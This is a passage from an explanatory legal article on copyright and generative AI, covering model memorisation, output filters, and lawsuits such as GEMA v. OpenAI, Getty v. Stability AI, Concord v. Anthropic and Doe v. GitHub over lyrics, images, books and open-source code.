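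By 2023, researchers had extracted training images from Stable Diffusion. In 2022 Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, said his company had compressed two billion images into a file of two to four gigabytes. That is one or two bytes per image, far too little to store them all, so any copies in the model must be exceptions. The illustrator would need to show that her drawing is one of them. The rates for books are measured in words, so they do not carry over to pictures or recorded songs.

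### Removing duplicates and filtering outputs

Developers can reduce memorisation through deduplication, which removes repeated text before training, although the Pile's builders deliberately repeated books. The long passages that the open models reproduced had appeared a median of 4 to 149 times in the training data, depending on the dataset and the prompt. But even when Barmina and colleagues counted only passages that appeared once, 6.6 per cent of Comma's unprompted outputs contained a long match. Deduplication may also miss a famous novel's best-known lines, because each page that quotes them is a different document.

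Further training on other material removes little of what a model has memorised. When another team continued training Comma on mostly Danish text, the share of outputs with long matches fell only from 13.6 to 11.4 per cent for prompts taken from the original data.

An output filter, like the one Anthropic put between Claude and its users, can stop a copy from reaching the public, but the passage stays in the weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's filter. A filter for exact matches may also miss a passage with slightly different punctuation. The results from commercial chatbots show that such safeguards can fail, but they can also limit how much text comes out, as when GPT-4.1 refused after one chapter.

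### What each kind of evidence can prove

Deliberately extracting text from a model can help an author show that the developer copied her book for training, even if it keeps its data secret. A long and distinctive match is very unlikely to be chance. She still has to rule out other sources, because a model can learn a quotation without training on the book. Phi 4, whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, could complete parts of Coates's book, but those parts were famous quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a Barack Obama speech. Failing to extract anything does not prove the developer left her book out. Extraction is also the main evidence on whether the weights are legally a copy.

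A model's ability to reproduce a work is weaker evidence of lost sales. Readers can pirate a novel more easily than they can extract it from a chatbot, and scattered passages do not replace a book. Cooper and colleagues think the case against a developer is stronger when a simple prompt produces the copy, and weaker when a plaintiff's lawyer has sent hundreds or thousands of prompts to get one. OpenAI makes a similar argument against *The New York Times*.

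Records of ordinary use, such as the 20 million ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI must hand over, bear directly on that argument. Even a low rate can produce many copies. If a million users each enter a prompt with a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a memorised passage, about a thousand will receive one. But a high total across all works would not show that anyone received part of this novelist's book. Memorisation varies even between books by the same author, so she needs evidence about her own titles. Cooper and colleagues doubt that a class action could settle the question for every author at once.

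## When an output or the model itself is an infringing copy

Suppose the novelist gets that evidence from a reader, who asked ChatGPT for the second chapter of her latest romance and received two pages of it, nearly word for word. She can sue over those pages even if OpenAI bought the book and a judge has ruled the training lawful. She has to prove that the output copies her work and that OpenAI is responsible for it, either alone or together with the reader.

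### Access and similarity

Plaintiffs can seldom prove copying directly, so courts let them prove it by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works share features chance would not explain. When one songwriter sues another, access can take up much of the trial, because the defendant can't have copied a tune she never heard. When the defendant is an AI developer, the training dataset usually settles whether it had access to the work. If the developer keeps the dataset secret, a long matching passage can serve as evidence of access instead.

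Access does not make up for weak similarity. The Ninth Circuit used to require less similarity when a plaintiff had strong proof of access, but it abandoned that rule in a 2020 case about Led Zeppelin's "Stairway to Heaven". The old rule would have left AI developers badly exposed to infringement claims, since a company that has copied much of the internet has had access to almost everything.

The novelist must then show that the output is substantially similar to the protected parts of her book. Courts in the Ninth Circuit first set aside ideas, facts and stock scenes. A jury then decides whether an ordinary reader would find the works similar as a whole. No particular number of words is safe. *The Nation* magazine lost the 1985 case in which the Supreme Court stressed market harm, although it had quoted only about 300 words of Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs.

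A summary can also infringe. In October 2025 Judge Stein allowed George R.R. Martin and other authors to pursue a claim over ChatGPT's outputs, including a detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones*. He held that a reasonable jury could find the summary substantially similar to the novel, and left fair use for later. The ruling helps newspapers less, because a reworded summary of a news story may take only the facts, which copyright doesn't protect.

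### Style and characters

The illustrator has no claim over a new picture that shares only her heavy outlines and muted greens, but a shared style can strengthen a claim over something more specific. In 1987 a New York judge held that the poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson* infringed a *New Yorker* cover by Saul Steinberg. Both pictures showed a few Manhattan blocks in detail, with the rest of the world shrunk into the distance. Anyone could use that idea, but the poster's artist had also copied the look of particular buildings. The judge treated the shared style as part of the expression he compared. If a model repeats the illustrator's composition as well as her style, she has grounds to sue.

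Copyright can also protect a character apart from any one picture of it, so a picture of Darth Vader eating breakfast can infringe even if no film contains the scene. The Ninth Circuit asks whether the character has physical as well as conceptual qualities, whether people would recognise it wherever it appears, and whether it is especially distinctive. A tough detective in a raincoat would fail this test, but the court held in 2015 that the Batmobile passed.

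Disney and Universal rely on this protection in their suit against Midjourney, which sells an image generator. They sued in 2025 over images of characters such as Bart Simpson and Darth Vader, and Warner Bros. sued a few months later, as Sizov recounts in *Midjourney* (2026). Midjourney replies that training on pictures of protected characters is fair use, and it wants to show that the studios do the same thing. A judge had ordered the studios to disclose their use of generative AI, but only where it led to images or video for consumers. Midjourney also wants records of internal uses, such as storyboarding. According to Sizov, the studios' lead lawyer, David Singer, had called its search for such documents a fishing expedition. Singer says the studios don't want to shut Midjourney down but want it to stop copying their films and shows.

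Grant's *Midjourney strikes back* (2026) names all three studios as targets of the demand. The studios are also getting evidence. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 a magistrate judge approved an agreed procedure requiring Midjourney to copy the training data for versions 4 to 8 of its models into storage that the studios' lawyers control. The parties are still gathering evidence, and the main infringement dispute is unresolved.

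The illustrator could use the same rule if she has a distinctive recurring character, such as a fox in a series of picture books. But a model is far more likely to reproduce Bart Simpson, whose picture is all over the internet, than her fox.

### Whether the user or the developer made the copy

In 2008, the Second Circuit held that customers who pressed "record" on a cable company's remote video recorder made the copies, although the company owned the machines. The court drew on the distinction between a print shop that copies a book for a customer, which can infringe, and a shop with a self-service photocopier, which generally does not make the copies its customers run off.

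Anthropic similarly argues in *Concord v. Anthropic* that the person who prompts Claude is the direct infringer. In March 2026 the music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO asked Judge Eumi Lee to rule that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and in its outputs, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic made its argument in an April reply, and added that it had long used safeguards against reproducing lyrics and had since strengthened them, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

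The photocopier comparison is imperfect because a customer at a photocopier brings the book, while someone who asks Claude for a lyric brings only a title and gets the words from a model that Anthropic trained and runs. The publishers' original complaint also alleged that a request for a song about the death of Buddy Holly had produced lines from Don McLean's "American Pie". That user didn't choose the song and might not recognise it, so it would be odd to treat him as the only copier. Anthropic's argument is stronger where a user sets out to defeat its safeguards.

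Anthropic also says that it collected the lyrics along with other web text and has no particular need for them. In August, the publishers responded that a company with no need for the lyrics has no fair use defence for taking them, and that Claude's outputs show why Anthropic copied them, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026). The first argument resembles the Third Circuit's reasoning in *Ross*, where the court refused to accept ease as a justification. The second is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's safeguards, since a company that wanted Claude to supply lyrics would be unlikely to block them.

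At a hearing in late October 2026, the judge called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and said she could not get clear answers about the categories of output in dispute, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. In early November, a judge in a separate suit over more than 20,000 songs dismissed the publishers' claims against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, but allowed them to amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

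### Copies that are rare or provoked

OpenAI responded to *The New York Times* that such copies are a rare fault and that the newspaper manipulated ChatGPT to get them. Rarity does not excuse a copy. A printer who pirates one book in a thousand still infringes that book's copyright. But rarity can help a developer on fair use, because a few stray copies hardly affect the market for the original, and it can lead a judge to grant a narrow order instead of a broad one.

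The provocation argument is that an owner who asks for a copy has consented to it. Anthropic also argues this, saying the publishers' own agents prompted many of the outputs they complain of. A federal appeals court rejected a version of the argument in 1994. An investigator for the portrait studio Olan Mills had taken the studio's photographs to a print shop and ordered copies. The shop argued that the studio had therefore authorised the copying, but the court disagreed because the investigator's job was to catch infringement. At least on that court's reasoning, a plaintiff's test prompts can prove that a system copies.

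The outputs that the studios generated prove less about what ordinary users receive. Midjourney wants all the prompts that the studios tried and all the results, including those that did not infringe. The request seems reasonable, because the number of failed attempts shows how hard the studios had to work to get infringing results.

Judge Stein can now decide issues in the *Times* case without a trial. In October 2026 news organisations asked him not to rule that training on their articles is fair use, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*. In early November, publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were waiting for his decision, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). Nobody can examine the outputs article by article for that many works, which favours arguments about training over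 arguments about particular copies.

### Developers' liability for users after Cox v. Sony

If a judge decides the user made the copy, the copyright owner can still try to hold the developer liable for helping. The Supreme Court made this much harder in March 2026 with *Cox v. Sony*, which Law360's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026* (2026) lists among the leading decisions of the year's first half.

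Record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, notices about subscribers who were sharing music illegally. Cox kept many of them connected, and the companies argued that it contributed to the infringement by serving people it knew were infringing. In 2019 a jury ordered Cox to pay $1 billion. The Supreme Court held that a provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it intends people to use its service to infringe, and that knowing they do so is not enough. A plaintiff can show this intent only if the provider induced the infringement or tailored the service to it.

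That removes the easiest argument against a chatbot's developer. In April 2025, Stein let the *Times* pursue a contributory claim because it had plausibly alleged that OpenAI knew, or had reason to know, that users were getting copies. After *Cox*, such knowledge is no longer enough. ChatGPT has many lawful uses, so it would be hard to call it a service tailored to copying newspapers. In *Concord*, the publishers dropped their contributory claim the night before Anthropic filed its April motion. The timing suggests that *Cox* was the reason, though they also dropped a vicarious claim.

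Copyright owners can still sue for inducement after *Cox*. Midjourney has asked the court to narrow the studios' case under that decision. The studios replied in August that Midjourney was misreading *Cox*, which they said still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. A company that advertises its image generator with pictures of famous characters is therefore in a worse position than one whose users happen to request them.

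Vicarious liability also remains available, because the justices ruled only on contributory infringement. A defendant is vicariously liable if it can control the infringement and profits directly from it, even if it didn't intend any. Control is easier to prove against OpenAI than against an internet provider, because a developer can filter what its model produces. Direct profit is harder to prove. The appeals court in *Cox* had rejected the vicarious claim because subscribers paid the same fee whether or not they infringed, and many chatbot users also pay a flat subscription. A plaintiff would need evidence that the infringing copies attracted customers.

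Owners therefore have good reason to argue that the developer itself makes the output. That argument fails when someone downloads a model such as Llama and runs it on their own computer, because Meta plays no part in producing the text. After *Cox*, the novelist would have little hope of holding Meta liable for that output, unless the file Meta released was already a copy of her book.

### GEMA v. OpenAI

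A German court has accepted that a model can contain a copy. GEMA, which collects royalties for about 100,000 music creators, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs. The songs included Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken", according to Conventus Law's *Landmark Ruling Of The Munich Regional Court (GEMA V OpenAI)*. ChatGPT had produced large parts of the lyrics word for word in answer to simple requests.

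On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA, inferring from the outputs of GPT-4 and GPT-4o that the models had memorised the songs. OpenAI had argued that its models hold no particular song, only what they have learned from all their training data. The judges held that European law defines reproduction broadly enough to include words stored as probabilities, as Hogan Lovells explains. According to the law firm Härting, the test is whether someone can get the lyrics out again. The mining exception did not help OpenAI, because keeping a whole lyric goes beyond analysing it.

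The judges also held that the answers in the chat window were copies, and that OpenAI, not the user, was responsible for them. OpenAI had chosen the training data and built and operated the models, while the users had typed only simple questions. In a non-binding opinion in November 2026, an adviser to the EU Court of Justice similarly suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini chatbot, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

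GEMA won an order to stop the copying, a right to information and damages, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). It lost its claim that ChatGPT violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. OpenAI's appeal is pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

The same Munich court has since ruled against Suno, a music generator, over six songs including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Suno denied copying the songs directly but admitted using "Forever Young" during development. Suno must disclose its profits, but the court has not decided on damages and the ruling is not final, according to laut.de's *KI-Urteil* (2026).

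### Getty Images v. Stability AI

A week before the Munich ruling, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held in the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) that Stable Diffusion is not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it. By the end of the trial, Getty Images, which licenses stock photographs, had dropped its claim over training because it had no evidence that any training took place in Britain. It had also dropped its claim over outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced them.

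Getty's remaining copyright claim relied on a British law that forbids a business to import or distribute an "article" that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an infringing copy. An article made abroad counts as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that training Stable Diffusion would have infringed copyright if done in Britain, so the finished model was an infringing copy when people downloaded it in Britain. But Getty did not claim that the model stored any of its photographs.

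Stability argued that an article must be a physical object. Smith rejected this because people now keep electronic copies in the cloud and Parliament had meant to cover storage "in any medium". But she held that an infringing copy must itself be a copy. She contrasted the model with a memory chip in an earlier case about Sony's PlayStation games. The chip had been an infringing copy for the fraction of a second in which it held the game's data, whereas Stable Diffusion had never held a photograph. Stability had copied photographs to make the model, but the weights were "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training.

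Smith also wrote that, if she was wrong about the law, she would have found that Stability had distributed several versions of its model for download, perhaps millions of times in Britain, and had reason to know that its training data included Getty's pictures. In a staff chat from June 2022, Emad Mostaque and others discussed how creators would object "when they perceive it to threaten their livelihoods". With these findings already made, a successful appeal could quickly lead to a finding of liability.

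Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on 16 December 2025. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (High Court of Justice, 2025), she called the issue novel and one on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". The law firm Burges Salmon says the main question is whether the model must at some point have stored a copy. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

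The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. GEMA proved that ChatGPT could reproduce nine texts, while Getty accepted that Stable Diffusion held none of its pictures. The blog TechnoLlama sees a large disagreement over whether models store anything, and objects to the Munich court's use of the word. It adds that the law gives authors control over reproduction, not memorisation, so the claim depends on whether the model can reproduce the work. On that view, a photographer who extracted her own picture from Stable Diffusion would be in GEMA's position. She might even win under Smith's reasoning, because she could claim that the model contains a copy, which Getty did not.

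### Andersen v. Stability AI

Visual artists suing in California argue that Stable Diffusion contains compressed copies of the pictures it trained on. Sarah Andersen, a cartoonist, and two other artists sued Stability, Midjourney and the art website DeviantArt in January 2023, and the plaintiffs later added Runway, which helped develop the model. In October 2023 Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the first complaint, partly because the plaintiffs had not explained what the model was supposed to contain. He also doubted that every output could infringe, even those that resembled no one's picture.

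The amended complaint relied on Mostaque's remark about compressing images and on research showing that users could sometimes recover training images. In August 2024 Orrick allowed the main copyright claims to proceed. He thought it didn't matter at that stage that the model might hold the works as mathematical representations. He also allowed a claim that Stability had induced infringement by distributing the model. That claim would now have to satisfy *Cox*.

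Orrick was only deciding whether the allegations were plausible, so the artists still have to prove them. If the judge requires proof of copying for each picture, most illustrators will lose on this theory, because the weights can hold copies of only a few pictures. In 2026 Evox Productions, which photographs cars, also sued Stability, Runway and DeviantArt over at least 100,000 pictures, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*.

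### Distribution, destruction and training abroad

If the weights contain a copy of the novel, a developer that releases them distributes the novel with every download. A developer that keeps its weights private would face a narrower claim, over the copies on its own servers.

The theory also makes it easier to ask for a model's destruction. US judges may order the destruction of infringing copies and of "other articles by means of which such copies" can be reproduced. The *Times* complaint asked for the destruction of models and datasets that incorporate its articles. A judge could refuse, and destroying a general-purpose model over a small number of memorised articles would seem disproportionate when a filter could block most of them. When Anthropic settled *Bartz*, it agreed to destroy its pirated book files but kept its models. Even so, the threat could raise the price of a settlement,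 because retraining a leading model costs far more than a licence for a few hundred songs.

Models also go out of date faster than courts decide cases. By the time Smith issued her final order in December 2025, Stability had retired all the relevant versions of its model.

Copyright law is national, so the place of training matters. Smith observed that Getty might be able to bring its training claim in the country where the training happened (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Getty has also sued Stability in the United States. Treating the weights as a copy would give owners a claim wherever the file goes. According to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, if Getty wins its appeal, a model trained abroad on unlicensed works could be an infringing copy in Britain.

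Developers could avoid such a ruling by keeping their models on servers abroad. Smith held that Stability's website imports nothing into Britain, because British users send their requests to foreign servers and never receive the weights. Taylor Wessing (2026) expects hosted models to escape liability even if Getty wins. The Munich order is harder to avoid. It forbids OpenAI to store the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany, but moving the servers would not prevent the separate infringement that occurs when ChatGPT gives the lyrics to German users.

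American copyright owners face another obstacle because fair use can excuse training even if the model holds copies, as Alsup ruled in *Bartz*. The novelist's two pages would distinguish her case from *Bartz*, where nobody alleged that users had received copies. But OpenAI could still argue that it should pay only for the two pages, not the whole model.

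## Code: open-source licences and missing attribution

Unlike the novelist, who never agreed to let OpenAI copy her book, the programmer agreed in advance to let anyone copy his code. He did so by publishing it under an open-source licence on GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing software. If a coding assistant reproduces the code, he complains that the assistant's developer relied on his permission but ignored its terms.

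### What the licences ask for

The MIT licence, one of the most popular open-source licences, lets anyone use, change and sell the code, provided they include the author's copyright notice and the licence text in "all copies or substantial portions" of the software. A bank can build MIT-licensed code into a secret trading program and owe the author nothing except that notice. The BSD and Apache licences ask for similar credit, and programmers call all three permissive.

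Copyleft licences add a duty to share derived works on the same terms. Under the best known, the GNU General Public License (GPL), anyone who distributes a program based on GPL code must offer its source code under the GPL. A company that only runs the program on its own computers can keep its changes private. The Affero version of the GPL narrows this exception by also covering modified programs that people use over a network. For a company that sells closed software, a stray GPL function is a greater risk than a stray MIT one, because complying with the GPL could mean publishing the company's own code.

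None of these licences requires a fee. The programmer gets credit, and sometimes other people's improvements, and either may help him find paid work.

### When breaking a licence is infringement

A copyright owner who licenses a work to the public generally gives up the right to sue users for infringement, unless they exceed the scope of the licence. Judge Jon Tigar explains this rule in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2024), a ruling in a suit by programmers against GitHub. Terms that limit the licence's scope are conditions, and copying in breach of one can infringe copyright. Breaking any other term, known as a covenant, or promise, is only a breach of contract.

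In the leading open-source case, *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), Robert Jacobsen ran a volunteer project that wrote software for controlling model trains. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of its files into a commercial product and left out the authors' names and copyright notices. The trial judge thought Katzer had at most broken a contractual promise, but the Federal Circuit disagreed, partly because the licence allowed copying "provided that" the user met its terms, wording that usually creates a condition. The court also recognised that programmers who charge nothing can still have an economic interest in credit, which brings them users, reputation and improvements. Katzer settled in 2010 for $100,000.

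In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit limited which licence terms a copyright owner can treat as conditions. Blizzard, which makes the online game *World of Warcraft*, forbade players to use bots, programs that play the game for them. The judges held that a player who used one broke a promise but did not infringe copyright, because running a bot does not involve copying or any other act that copyright reserves to the owner. Otherwise, a software company could use copyright to enforce any rule it set for users.

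An attribution term should pass both tests. The MIT licence lists its notice requirement as a condition, and someone who breaks it has copied the code, which is one of the owner's exclusive rights. Tigar thought the attribution terms in the programmers' licences were probably conditions too.

### One function from repository to suggestion

Suppose our programmer publishes a 40-line function that sorts postal addresses. His copyright notice and the MIT licence are in a separate file in the same repository. An AI developer who downloads the whole repository, including that file, does not breach the licence.

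Its engineers then extract the code for a training dataset and leave out the licence file. The dataset now contains a copy of the function without the notice, which on a plain reading breaks the condition. The developer will reply that training is fair use, so it never needed his permission and does not have to meet the conditions attached to it.

Training the model on the function makes more copies without the notice but breaks no other term of the MIT licence, which has no rule against training or commercial use. A programmer who had chosen the GPL might argue that the model is based on his code, so anyone who distributes the model must do so under the GPL. That argument is difficult to make if the model has retained nothing recognisable from his function.

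Months later, someone at a delivery company asks the coding assistant for a way to sort addresses. If the model writes a different function that does the same job, it has not copied his code and the licence is irrelevant. If it produces his 40 lines almost exactly, the notice should accompany them only if they are a "substantial portion" of his software. They would be if his project contained little else, but probably not if it ran to half a million lines.

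When the delivery company then releases the function in its app, it distributes his code without the notice, and nobody there has seen the licence. Users of these tools may therefore also be liable for breach of contract, according to the National Law Review's *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case*. The article recommends turning on a filter that blocks matches with public code, or a reference feature that identifies the matching code so that the user can find its licence and comply.

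### Why programmers sued under section 1202

The owner of an American work must register it with the Copyright Office before suing for infringement, and must have registered it early to claim statutory damages. Few open-source programmers register their code, which may change every week. Courts have generally not required registration for claims under section 1202 of the DMCA, which restricts removing copyright management information (CMI), such as the notice in an MIT licence.

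Section 1202(b) prohibits anyone without authority from intentionally removing copyright management information (CMI), or from distributing copies of a work knowing that someone has removed it. They must also know, or have reasonable grounds to know, that this will "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal an infringement" (quoted in Contreras, 2026), so forgetting to include a notice does not violate the section.

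A court can award between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation, and the owner does not have to prove a loss. The programmers who sued GitHub in 2022 showed how large the total could be. They assumed that each of 1.2 million users of Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, had received one output that broke section 1202, and counted three violations per output:

1,200,000 × 3 × $2,500 = $9 billion

The calculation depends entirely on treating every uncredited suggestion as a violation, and the courts have since rejected that.

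### Doe v. GitHub in the trial court

The programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in California on 3 November 2022, under the name Doe to stay anonymous. OpenAI had developed Codex, a model that writes code, and a modified version powered Copilot. The programmers wanted to represent everyone in the United States who had offered work on GitHub since 2015 under one of the site's suggested licences, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Accepts Appeal In GitHub DMCA AI Case*.

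The programmers brought twelve claims, including fraud, negligence, unfair competition and breach of California's privacy law, but did not sue for copyright infringement. Tigar first dismissed most of these claims but let the main section 1202 and licence claims continue. The programmers returned with a fifth plaintiff and eight claims (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024). In January 2024 Tigar permanently dismissed several more, including unjust enrichment and unfair competition, leaving one claim under the DMCA and two for breach of contract.

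The DMCA claim failed in the trial court because Judge Tigar required the output to be identical to the original work. Three of the five programmers had prompted Copilot to produce code resembling their own, but none had obtained an exact copy. They also conceded that Copilot's suggestions were more often modifications of existing code than exact copies.

The programmers also pointed to an optional filter that GitHub introduced in July 2022, arguing that GitHub would not need it if Copilot never copied. The filter compares each suggestion, along with its surrounding code, against public code on GitHub in stretches of about 150 characters. Tigar answered that having a filter did not make Copilot more likely to reproduce *their* code. The programmers also cited a study by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, which found that larger models memorise more. But the same study found that Copilot "rarely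 emits memorized code in benign situations". In June 2024 Tigar dismissed the DMCA claim for good.

Courts had disagreed about whether section 1202 requires an identical copy. In 2023 a federal court in Texas held that it does not, and Tigar acknowledged that decision but followed courts in his own circuit. The weakness of requiring an identical copy is that someone could steal a program, delete the author's name, change one line and escape liability. In September 2024 Tigar allowed the programmers to appeal before the rest of the case had finished, and put the case on hold.

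### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

The appeal was about whether section 1202(b) requires an identical copy, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github*. The Authors Guild and publishers' associations filed a brief for the programmers. The Authors Alliance, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a group of law professors and two technology trade groups supported the companies.

On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled for the companies in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*. Judge Eric Miller (2026) first rejected their argument that the programmers lacked standing, meaning an injury real enough to bring a case in federal court. He found it sufficient that the programmers had plausibly alleged a substantial risk that Copilot would reproduce their code without credit.

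The plaintiffs lost over what it means to "remove" copyright management information (CMI). By their own account, Copilot learns statistical patterns from billions of lines of code and predicts the most likely continuation of a prompt. Miller concluded that Copilot creates new works "that never contained that information", rather than taking an existing copy and deleting its notice. A plaintiff must show that the defendant removed or altered CMI on a copy of an existing work, and pointing to similar code without a notice does not prove this.

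The ruling avoids the weakness in Tigar's test, because someone who changes one line of a stolen program has still removed the notice from it. But an exact copy might not violate section 1202(b) if the model generated it afresh. The judges' reading fits the statute better than the programmers' does, because a notice has to be present before anyone can remove it. Still, it seems odd to call 40 reproduced lines a new work, especially if the model memorised them. A programmer who finds his code in Copilot's output can still register it and sue for infringement.

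If anyone removed his notice, it was probably the engineers who prepared the dataset. The programmers made this accusation in their *Doe 1 Appellant Brief* (2025), which has a heading about the intentional removal of CMI from their licensed code. At the hearing in February 2026, their lawyer, Jesse Panuccio, told the judges that developers strip CMI both in training and in output, as quoted in Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes* (2026). But the Ninth Circuit held that the programmers had forfeited this "input" theory and did not decide whether it was right. They had not given the court enough notice that they wished to pursue it, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*.

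The companies' supporters read the decision as a limit on section 1202 as a whole. In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Joe Mullin (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation says the programmers were trying to turn a narrow provision into a new source of liability. The technology trade association CCIA says in its post *Doe v. Github* (2026) that section 1202 targets piracy and creates no duty to put credits on a new work that merely resembles an old one. CCIA accepts that AI-written code can still lead to liability, and that close similarity can be circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice.

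The programmers' argument starts from Congress's purpose in section 1202. Bersh (2026) writes in *Beyond Infringement* that the section was meant to ensure that people who use a work online know its terms. A Copilot user who receives MIT-licensed code without the licence doesn't know its terms, whether an engineer deleted the notice or the model never produced it. That is a good reason for Congress to change the law, but a model that merely omits a notice has not removed it.

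### What remains of the case

The two contract claims survived because the appeal did not concern them. One accuses all the companies of breaking the open-source licences, and the other accuses GitHub alone of selling licensed material. Usually the copyright owner argues that licence terms are conditions, as the programmer did in *Jacobsen* so that he could sue for infringement. Here OpenAI made that argument about attribution, and it became the defendants' main legal argument against the licence claim. OpenAI said the programmers should therefore have sued for infringement and had no contract claim. Tigar held that an owner may choose which of the two claims to bring.

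OpenAI can still dispute whether it ever agreed to a licence, since fair use would have made one unnecessary. But even if the programmers prove a breach, they may win very little. Tigar struck out their request for the companies' profits from the breach, holding that California law does not normally allow such a claim where a valid contract defines the parties' rights. He also refused punitive damages, leaving only compensation for the programmers' own losses.

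Damages for a missing attribution notice are hard to calculate when the code is free. The programmer would have to show, for instance, that a client would have hired him after seeing his name. Owners who also sell the code under a second licence are in a better position, but most individual programmers don't do this. Artifex offers its document software, Ghostscript, free under a copyleft licence, or for a fee to companies that don't want to share their own code. When it sued the South Korean company Hancom for breaching the GPL, a California judge held in 2017 that a jury could base damages on the price of the commercial licence.

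Proper credit also would not make up for a lost job. If our programmer lost his job because Copilot can write new code and his employer needed fewer programmers, he would have lost it even if Copilot had credited every line it copied.

### How much of a program copyright protects

The programmer could avoid the problems with section 1202 by registering his code and suing for infringement. He would then have to prove that Copilot copied material that copyright protects, which is often difficult with code.

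Since *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), courts have generally filtered out the unprotected parts of a program before comparing it with an alleged copy. They discard its methods and anything that efficiency, hardware, compatibility or common practice dictated. For example, any address sorter has to read addresses, compare them and put them in order. Its author chose the names, the comments and perhaps an unusual arrangement of steps, but a model that rewrites the function may change all of these.

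The 2022 complaint describes a prompt asking Codex for a function that tests whether a number is even. Codex returned an answer from *Eloquent JavaScript*, a programming textbook, including a pair of question marks that the book had left as an exercise for the reader. The question marks are strong evidence of copying, but there are few sensible ways to test whether a number is even, so copyright may protect almost nothing in the function.

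*Google v. Oracle* shows that copyright may protect some code only weakly. The Supreme Court ruled that Google's copying of part of Java's interface was fair use. It assumed that copyright protected the copied lines but considered them further from the core of copyright than most programs. It also took into account that Google had written its own code to carry out each task.

Earlier in the case, a jury had also found that Google infringed nine lines of code called rangeCheck, which test whether a range of numbers fits within a list. The trial judge, William Alsup, who later presided over *Bartz*, told the lawyers that he had written blocks of code like it a hundred times. The Federal Circuit upheld the finding of infringement, but the two sides had agreed to zero damages so the appeal could proceed.

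Longer and more specialised code is easier to protect. In October 2022 Tim Davis, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University, posted examples of Copilot producing large parts of his code for sparse matrices, which are tables of mostly zeros. He said the filter for public code was switched on. A GitHub engineer replied that the output was similar but different. Someone in Davis's position has a much better infringement claim than one who wrote an address sorter, because he made more choices that another expert would have made differently. But models most readily memorise routine code, which copyright protects least.

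### Missing credits in news articles

News publishers have made the input theory their main argument under section 1202, and they can often identify the software that removed the credits. The Intercept, an investigative news site, alleges that OpenAI built training sets for its GPT models with two programs that extract the main text from a web page. One program, Dragnet, could not keep the author and title. The other, Newspaper, could, but The Intercept alleges that OpenAI chose to leave them out so that its files would be consistent.

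Raw Story and AlterNet, two news sites under common ownership, sued OpenAI in February 2024 over thousands of articles. Like the programmers, they relied on section 1202 and did not claim infringement. That November, Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed their suit for lack of standing and refused to let them amend it, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2024). She thought the missing bylines had not injured them and their real grievance was that OpenAI had used their articles without paying. The law professor Dennis Crouch shared some of her doubts, and his *Raw Story v. OpenAI* (2024) ranked section 1202 claims among the weakest that copyright owners had brought against AI companies.

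Judge Jed Rakoff, in the same courthouse, allowed The Intercept's claim. He compared the injury to harm courts have long recognised in copyright suits, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Intercept Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). In April 2025 Judge Stein also let the *Daily News* and the Center for Investigative Reporting pursue claims that OpenAI had removed copyright management information, but dismissed the equivalent claim by *The New York Times* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025).

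On 4 December 2026 the Second Circuit revived the suit by Raw Story and AlterNet. The judges accepted that extracting an article's text involves reproducing it, and unauthorised reproduction is a familiar copyright injury. They ordered the trial court to let the publishers amend their complaint, according to Raw Story (2026), itself a plaintiff.

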